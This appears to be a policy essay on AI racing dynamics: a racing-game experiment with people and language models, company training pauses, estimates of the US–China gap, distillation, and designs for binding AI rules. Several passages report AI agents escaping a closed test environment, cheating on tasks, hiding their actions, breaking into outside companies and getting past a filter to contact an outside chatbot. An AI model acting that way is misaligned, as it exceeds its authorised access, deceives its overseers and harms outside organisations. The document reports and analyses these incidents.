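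Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also predicted that people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction was correct. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

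Domingos and Han then added the group with a maximum of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference between this group and the others is hard to interpret because they ran it later and its mix of nationalities was different. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a 60 percent maximum and 43 percent in the group with a 90 percent maximum. When they controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, they found no significant difference between the groups after the first round.

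The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. Players were more likely to be unsafe if their rival had been unsafe in the previous round. The coefficient is about 0.6, which means the odds were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. But in the statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, the coefficient is only 0.28, or 1.3 times the odds, and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. That model allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout the race, so part of the larger effect may come from differences between pairs rather than from players reacting to each other.

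Despite the title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. In one of the two fullest analyses, players who were behind were more likely to be unsafe if both players had just been safe, but the result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048). In the other, which leaves out each player's first choice, it is not significant. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more unsafe, possibly because unsafe play had put them ahead.

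The experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe play, because every player had a rival and could win the same prize. To test that, researchers would need a comparison group in which people developed alone, or in which two companies shared the prize no matter who finished first. People in such a group might still choose Unsafe more than half the time, since it paid more in each round even without the prize.

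A setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas in most models of an AI race a disaster harms everyone. Shared risk might make players more careful, or it might tempt each of them to leave precautions to the other. The experiment tests neither possibility. A volunteer playing for £2 is also a poor substitute for an executive who has months to decide and answers to a board.

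### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, with each model running both companies. Domingos and Han are among the authors, so the study is not an independent check on the first. The models differed greatly in how often they were unsafe in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
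|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73% to 83% |

Models with similar averages could follow very different rules. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when the risk was high. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level of risk. People differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

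A short description of the company's executive could change a model's play more than the rules did. When the prompt described an executive who loved risk instead of one who avoided it, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to their play. If a company let AI agents decide how carefully to develop its next system, the wording of their instructions might therefore matter more than a rival's actions.

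The models may not have understood the race, however. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The researchers did not test the seven models this way, so those models' moves are weak evidence of strategy.

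Adding competitors had no consistent effect either. In races with three, four and five companies, respectively, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Race models usually predict more danger with more teams, but these results are only weak evidence against that prediction, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of companies.

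The study also found that, of five facts known before each choice, the rival's last move best predicted whether a person would choose Unsafe. But a statistical method that used all five scored only 54 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. So unsafe conduct may spread from one competitor to another, but most of what made these players choose Unsafe remains unexplained.

### What Anthropic and the employees promised

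Companies' actions are better evidence about AI development than a game, although we can't know what would have happened in 2026 without the competition. The clearest sign of competitive pressure came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

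With this change, Anthropic explicitly made its caution depend on its rivals. Anthropic lost some of the trust that the old pledge had earned, and a competitor close behind could no longer expect it to stop. Outsiders can compare the two versions of the policy, but they would find it much harder to check whether Anthropic had a significant lead at a particular moment.

A weaker promise does not prove that a company became less careful, however. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, cites an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Anthropic therefore gave up some of its lead during months when it no longer promised to do so.

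*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed in July by employees of the leading companies, warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

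The signatories were well placed to know about the pressure, but the letter does not name any test that a company skipped because of it. Signing did not commit anyone to slow down, so outsiders can verify little apart from the names. Executives also have a reason to blame competition, because that makes the speed of development look less like their own choice. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

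### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's first pause followed a serious failure in July, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to share. Martin writes that the agents organised themselves to escape a closed test environment, cheat on their tasks and hide what they were doing.

On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning of its newest models for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.) OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began giving customers GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

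The second pause also followed a failure. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training got past a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

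On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

OpenAI lost weeks of training time and a product launch planned for October. Martin adds that Altman said safety concerns would delay the company's stock market listing. Outsiders can confirm some of this. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and customers can see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not arrive. But the public has to rely on OpenAI for the dates when training stopped and restarted. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident it had more safeguards, so OpenAI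 also decides when to resume.

These pauses show that a leading company will give up some speed after something has gone visibly wrong. They are weaker evidence of how careful it was beforehand. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI had trained models that could all use what was in effect a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after the attack.

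### Anthropic moves a training run to January

Anthropic also paused some training in the summer. Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called such temporary changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also said companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent further incidents.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei denied that a security incident had caused the delay and said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also promised that when a new model advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

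Anthropic was also moving over 100 more employees to safety and security projects, after dozens had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and it said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also held back the general release of new advanced models, which Amodei said had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But it released updated versions of its Mythos and Fable models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

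Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic probably lacked the significant lead that its February policy required for a pause, yet it delayed anyway. The delay looks smaller given how fast the company now works. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

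The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Some of the buying may have come from index funds, because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the end of that day. But AI stocks fell when several AI companies called for a slowdown in September. One day's trading is therefore weak evidence of what the delay will cost the company. That depends more on whether customers leave if a rival releases a better model first.

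Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. That is mostly right, but Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the document it filed on 26 October to sell shares. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real. It is harder to check whether Anthropic used the time well, and Anthropic decides for itself when the work is good enough. Outside evaluators could check both if they had the employee-like access that Amodei promised.

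### What the others released

Competitors continued to release models while OpenAI and Anthropic held some of their work back. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, according to Hindustan Times. Because the model is open, Meta cannot withdraw it. Two days later, xAI released Grok 4.6, according to 9to5Mac. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, iClarified reported. On 30 September, two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. Business Today reported that Google restricted access to Argon at first.

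The heads of Google's and xAI's AI work had agreed with Amodei's call to slow down in mid-September. Their agreement did not commit either company to a date or a limit, so Google broke no promise by announcing Argon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested the industry did not need to slow down together, but he also said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. As with OpenAI's training, outsiders have only the company's own statement as evidence of the reason.

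Public releases are poor evidence that a developer traded safety for speed. A company that launches a model two days after a rival's setback may have finished its tests on schedule, and one that restricts access may be doing so as a precaution. Outsiders would need to know which tests Google, Meta or xAI had planned, which ones each company ran, and what it did about the results to tell whether it gave up any safety.

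### Why a company might slow down

Restraint does not prove that competition is harmless, or even that a company slowed down for safety. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists several explanations for the August pauses. The companies might be trying to shut out competitors, spend less before selling shares, or cope with a shortage of computing power. They might also be frightened by what their models can do.

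| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidents alarmed the company** | Pauses soon after failures | OpenAI's pauses fit. Anthropic says no security incident caused its November delay. |
| **The company feared theft** | Most of the effort goes into security | Anthropic built restricted clusters, but also moved staff to work on alignment. |
| **Money or computing power was short** | The chips for the delayed run are missing or busy with other work | The public cannot see how the companies divide up their chips. |
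| **The company wanted good publicity** | Cheap delays with prominent announcements | Anthropic announced its delay prominently, but had already told investors about it as a risk. |
| **Rivals had slowed down** | Delays soon after a competitor's delay | Anthropic disclosed its delay four weeks after OpenAI shelved a model. |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Better security keeps dangerous models away from criminals and foreign governments, but it also protects trade secrets, so Anthropic would want it even if the company cared only about profit. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) notes that the announcement came as criticism from the AI safety community was growing, which gave the company a reason to advertise a delay it might have needed anyway. Publicity explains the timing of Amodei's essay better than it explains the delay, because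 a company that only wanted praise would have had little reason to list the delay first among the risks to its investors.

The last explanation in the table matters most for race models. If companies slow down when their rivals do, competition is making them move faster than they would choose to alone, as in the assurance game. One delay following another is far too little evidence to establish this, especially since Anthropic may have made its decision before OpenAI shelved the model. Stronger evidence would be several companies lengthening their testing each time a competitor fell back and shortening it each time a competitor caught up.

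### Carelessness without a race

Safety lapses, too, may have explanations other than competition. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. KTVU reports that Meta blamed a set-up mistake in a test run by the security company Irregular. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

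Four competitors with similar failures might all have been rushing, or they might have been using new and poorly understood methods, in which case a single developer with no rivals could have made the same mistakes. The two explanations are hard to separate because haste can cause carelessness. If a team has to finish a test in three days instead of ten, it has less time to check that the test system is cut off from the internet. A resulting accident would look like a simple error even if competition was the reason for the deadline.

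Internal records could help show whether competition or carelessness led to an accident. If an engineer warned that a test environment was unsafe and a manager went ahead because a rival was about to release a model, competition played a part. If nobody noticed the problem and there was no hurry, carelessness is the better explanation. Investigators could also compare how long a company tested similar models when it was well ahead and when a rival was close. Shorter testing in close races would suggest competition, since carelessness should affect both cases equally. Anthropic's February policy is the nearest thing to such a record so far, but it is evidence that competition changed what a company promised, not that it caused an accident.

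Anthropic's postponed training run could provide better evidence. The company could tell an outside evaluator exactly which security and alignment work it has to finish before the run starts, and let the evaluator publish whether it did. The result would be most informative if a competitor released a stronger model in the meantime. If Anthropic then started the run with the work unfinished, outsiders could see that it had given up safety for speed. If it kept waiting even as customers left, it would show that at least one company can resist competitive pressure.

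## Does slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

When Anthropic postponed its training run, it risked losing customers to other American companies. In Washington, the main objection to a slowdown is about China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks saying the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Amodei partly agrees. In a passage Qian quotes, he writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

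Both men assume that each month of pause shortens the American lead by a month. That is right only if Chinese developers keep their speed when the Americans slow down.

### How far apart the competitors are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

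American developers are close together on this index. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 154 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has 150. That puts OpenAI less than two months behind Google and Anthropic about three and a half months behind, though the margins of error overlap. In spring 2025, Google took the record from OpenAI and lost it 16 days later. An American company that stopped for six months while the others continued would probably lose its place to another American company.

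Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary more. Epoch AI published one in May 2026 for open-weight models, which anyone can download. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports one by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Business Today (2026) reports another from Stanford University's AI Index.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025** | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
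| **Epoch AI, early 2026** | The best open-weight models and the best closed ones | 4 months on average |
| **AI Security Institute, 2026** | Two Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed ones, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| **Stanford, March 2026** | The top Chinese and American models in a ranking by users | 2.7 percent |
| **ChinaTalk, December 2026** | Chinese and American developers | 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 if China could not follow closely |

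Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, so comparing open and closed models is not the same as comparing Chinese and American ones. A skill in one field, such as hacking, can spread faster than general ability. Users comparing two answers to an everyday question may miss a difference that would be obvious on a hard research task, so the Stanford figure is compatible with a gap of several months.

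The size of a lead can also look different in points than in months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed models by four months and by 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the average rate. The figures differ because closed models had gained those 8 points unusually quickly.

All these estimates depend on when companies release their models. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The lead may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months. On an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 points and the best Chinese model 47.

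Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The relevant figure for a pause is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If Chinese developers are six months behind but can progress only half as fast as the Americans did, they will need a year.

### Why following costs less than leading

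Much of China's speed comes from fast following, or copying a leader's outputs, methods and proven choices instead of discovering them. The best-known form is distillation. In testimony to the US Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) defined it as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another.

Distillation is cheap because the leader has already paid for the trial and error. If a model learning to program solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, the leader pays for all 200, while the follower can ask the finished model and pay for one answer. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques. It also cites a study in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from a stronger one and raised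 its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

A follower saves money in other ways too. It can wait for prices to fall before buying the specialised data and practice tasks that the leader used, and it can skip methods that the leader has shown don't work. It may also steal promising techniques or hear about them at parties in San Francisco.

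ChinaTalk bases its estimate of how much all this helps Chinese developers on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects the total reduction is somewhat larger when the other savings are included. Hindustan Times cites a separate estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. These figures rest on little direct evidence, since nobody has seen Chinese developers work without American models to learn from.

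If the estimates are roughly right, slowing the leader also slows the follower. Some Chinese executives see this dependence on the leader as a weakness. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He reportedly thought that copying could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

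### What limits on computing power or automated research would do

One of ChinaTalk's two scenarios restricts what goes into building AI, by limiting either computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose part of its lead as a result, but probably not all of it.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that Chinese developers on their own would progress as fast as the Americans but 12 months behind, and that fast following halves this gap to six months. Suppose also that the 12-month gap comes entirely from the Americans having 16 times as much computing power. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth three months.

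If American companies gave up half of their computing power, they would lose one doubling, or three months. Chinese developers would then be nine months behind on their own. How much of that they could recover by copying is uncertain, so the table includes two possibilities:

| American computing power | Gap without copying | Gap if copying recovers half | Gap if copying always recovers six months |
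|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| **Cut by half** | 9 months | 4.5 months | 3 months |
| **Cut by three quarters** | 6 months | 3 months | 0 months |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for the deepest cut, because a follower that has nearly drawn level has little left to copy.

The time that each doubling of computing power adds to the lead is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so a doubling adds about four to seven months. But the whole lead would then be longer too, so halving a sixteenfold advantage would still remove a quarter of the lead from computing power, however much time a doubling adds.

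A limit on automated research would work by slowing progress. If it halved the speed of American companies for six months, they would lose three months of progress. Their six-month lead would shrink to 4.5 months if Chinese developers, with less to copy, slowed enough to offset half of that loss. If Chinese developers did not depend on copying at all, as Sacks and Amodei assume, the lead would shrink to three months. At half speed for two years, the American companies would lose their whole lead in either case.

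### What holding back finished models would do

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep developing at full speed but test each finished model longer before release. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. It expects the true gap to stay the same or widen.

Suppose American companies hold every model for an extra six months before releasing it. The newest model that Chinese developers can copy is then six months old, and without copying they would still be 12 months behind. If copying closes half of the distance between 12 months and six, they end up nine months behind the best American systems, compared with six months without the delay. Customers see a gap of only three months because they compare released models.

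The effect would take time to appear, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on the market. The American companies would also lose sales, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of that revenue would go to China.

Delaying a model's release for longer gives evaluators time to find faults before the public can misuse it. But the delay does little about accidents inside the company, and developers can still use the new model to build the next one.

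### Chips, theft and Chinese inventions

Both scenarios assume that China stays short of chips. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, remote access to foreign data centres provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power, and smuggled chips provide another fifth. A US rule restricting this remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November, might be delayed until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

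The loss looks smaller for China as a whole. If doubling computing power is worth three months, losing a quarter of its computing power would set China back by little more than one month, and losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the setback to about two and a half months. Moonshot would suffer more because it relies more on foreign data centres. Mint also describes possible ways around the rule, such as renting through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan.

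Chinese-made chips are unlikely to make up the difference soon. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. But the same article cites an Institute for Progress forecast that China's computing power will grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to 8.8 million in 2027. If American companies froze their computing power for that year, they would lose about three months of their lead, or a little over one month if China also lost all remote access. The leader therefore loses more of its lead the longer a freeze lasts, whereas the loss from a one-time cut does not grow if both sides expand at the same rate afterwards.

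Theft would undermine both scenarios and Aschenbrenner's plan for a national lead. Holding a model back for six more months gives spies more time to steal it, though the thief would still need chips to run the model and build on it.

Companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the actions it takes when it writes and tests code for a customer, and Chinese developers can train on those actions.

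If the safeguards stopped distillation completely, the gap in the example would grow to 12 months, but Chinese progress would no longer depend on American progress. A six-month pause would then shrink the gap by the full six months, to six. With copying, the same pause would leave a gap of three months. Stopping distillation would therefore cause a pause to shrink the lead by more months, but the United States would still end up further ahead.

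Independent Chinese invention is harder to predict. DeepSeek has developed methods that make models much more efficient, and Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of a new architecture, not distillation. ChinaTalk replies that Chinese inventions also help American companies, which can run more experiments and have produced more inventions of their own. Qian adds that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. This makes a sudden Chinese lead unlikely, but a discovery as important as reasoning models could gain its inventor several months if kept secret.

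### When a few weeks could be decisive

The case against slowing down is strongest if AI is about to speed up AI research. CNAS (2026) warned in June that distillation lets Chinese developers secure gains just as AI approaches this point. It noted that the Chinese company MiniMax already claims one of its models helped with its own training.

Suppose American companies pause for eight months just before automated research makes progress four times as fast. Chinese developers, who are six months behind, continue at their usual speed. They reach the same point after six months, then make eight months of ordinary progress in the remaining two. When the Americans resume, the Chinese developers lead by eight months of ordinary progress, instead of the two months they would have led by without the speed-up. That lead stays the same as long as both sides progress at the faster rate.

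China's shortage of chips would weaken this effect, because automated researchers need computing power both to run and to do experiments. Fast following would also stop helping once there was no leader to follow. But the example shows why the size of the gap matters. A five-month pause would be safe with a nine-month gap but not with a four-month one.

Hidden progress makes such a mistake more likely. Chinese developers now release their models quickly, partly because small companies need new products to attract investors. A government project would not need to attract investors, and a country hoping to overtake a paused rival would have good reason to keep its progress secret. American officials might then realize too late that they had paused for too long.

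### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The two governments could reduce this danger by slowing down together. In late September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

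On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said neither should have illusions about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

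By early December, there was still no public sign of an agreed alert threshold or of any limit on either country's developers. The American rule on overseas data centres took effect on the second day of the Shenzhen summit, so the two governments were competing over chips while they discussed safety.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship could bear, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

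Warnings about accidents would not slow anyone down, but they could give each side some practice at believing the other, which matters in an assurance game.

### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement to slow down would need much closer observation, and how close depends on what the two countries agreed to limit:

- **Computing power.** Inspectors would have to count chips and check what they were doing, because the same data centre can train a new model or serve customers. A count of declared chips inside China would have missed about two fifths of its supply before the November rule, since that part was smuggled or abroad.
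- **Automated research.** Inspectors would have to know what AI agents were doing inside each company. A chip count would not tell them, and looking inside would expose trade secrets.
- **Release dates.** Everyone can see when a company releases a model, but only insiders know when it was finished and whether they have been using it since.

Inspectors would not have to find every chip. If doubling computing power is worth three months, a country that secretly kept 20 percent more than it declared would gain less than a month. A few missing crates of chips would not be a serious breach, though a large secret project would be. Inspections would have to be stricter if automated research made each month more valuable.

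The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes that, as groundwork, the US government help build a fully verifiable data centre and fund research on verification, and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring computing power. This monitoring needs no Chinese consent, so it could begin before any treaty. Nvidia's new technology for tracking where its chips are might help too, although China would have little reason to trust a tool built to enforce American export controls.

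China would still object to inspections of confidential models even if inspectors had good tools. Limits on computing power may therefore be easier to agree on than limits on automated research, because inspectors could do more of the checking without examining a model.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the British think tank Chatham House, argue that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They point to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new rules for banks. They also warn that a shared disaster does not guarantee cooperation, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19. In their examples, governments did best when they could use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. They therefore recommend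 drafting treaty texts in advance and agreeing on which events would trigger emergency powers.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that required them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. They did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. The alert channel of September 2026, which came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, resembles the notification convention. After an AI crisis, governments might likewise agree quickly on warnings but much later on limits, possibly too late for the limits to matter.

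A crisis could also make the race worse, as the launch of Sputnik did during the Cold War. If an AI agent from one country shut down hospitals in the other, the victim's government might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, so it would matter a great deal whether anyone was staffing the channel between the two governments.

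## Can rules bind competitors and still be revised?

A law or agreement can slow a race only if each competitor expects the others to obey it, which depends partly on how hard it is to change. Companies or officials who can easily change a limit are likely to do so when a rival gets close, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. But a rule they can hardly change goes out of date, as compute thresholds did when reasoning models arrived.

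### Why nobody believes a promise that is easy to break

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a promise fails if the person who made it will later want to break it. One of their examples is a government that says it will never build dams to protect houses on a flood plain. If people believed this, nobody would build there. But people know the government will want to protect any houses that exist, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. The government makes the best choice available at each moment, yet it ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

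The same thing can happen with a safety test for AI. Suppose a regulator announces that any developer whose new model fails the test must wait six months before using it. For one developer, the wait would cost $4 billion. It can spend $1 billion on extra safety work that lowers its chance of failing from 50 to 10 percent. If the regulator is certain to enforce the wait, this work saves an average of $1.6 billion, which is more than it costs, so it is worth doing.

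But when a model fails, a foreign rival may be only two months behind, and the regulator will be tempted to make an exception. The prospect of an exception discourages safety work even before anyone asks for one. If the developer thinks the chance of enforcement is only 50 percent, the safety work saves $0.8 billion on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it. The developer would need to be at least 62.5 percent sure of enforcement to do the work. Without the work, the regulator faces failed models five times as often, with the same temptation each time.

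Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them, and slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, a two-year delay between Congress passing a new economic rule and the rule taking effect, so that politicians couldn't use a change to escape a present difficulty. Two years is too long for AI, but a shorter delay could work the same way. If a looser limit took effect 90 days after it was adopted, a developer could not use it to respond to a rival's launch next week.

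Rules can also allow exceptions but attach a penalty to using them. Susanne Lohmann showed in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) that a government can do better if it incurs a penalty for overruling its central bank than if it can never overrule it or can do so freely. The penalty limits intervention to serious cases. An AI regulator might similarly be allowed to waive a failed test only if it publishes the result and defends the decision before a legislature.

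Neither method fully separates good reasons for changing a rule from bad ones. A company that wants a looser limit will usually say that the facts have changed, and sometimes it will be right.

### Five designs in December 2026

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #188* that it also gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards.

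Illinois's SB 315, which Amodei dates to early 2026, is a transparency law. He lists it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. These laws make developers disclose how they test their models and report serious incidents. Mowshowitz supports requiring risk reports but doubts that legislators can write a requirement that is hard for companies to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate scaling policy of its own.

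Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. In July 2026, OpenAI similarly suggested that independent industry organisations check models, and opposed direct government regulation of them, according to Inc. Russia. A standards body can revise a test at its next meeting, which is faster than most legislatures can amend a law, but its standards bind only companies that accept them, unless a law or contract requires compliance.

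On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend that period, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

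Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a rival plan a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

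| Design | Who sets the limit | What triggers it | How it is revised | Penalty | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | The companies, through shared standards | A company's signature | The signatories agree on a change | None in law | A company under pressure stops complying |
| **Illinois SB 315** | The state legislature, which requires disclosure but no slowdown | Developing a model the law covers, or a serious incident | The legislature amends the law | State enforcement of the duty to disclose | Developers file good reports and keep racing |
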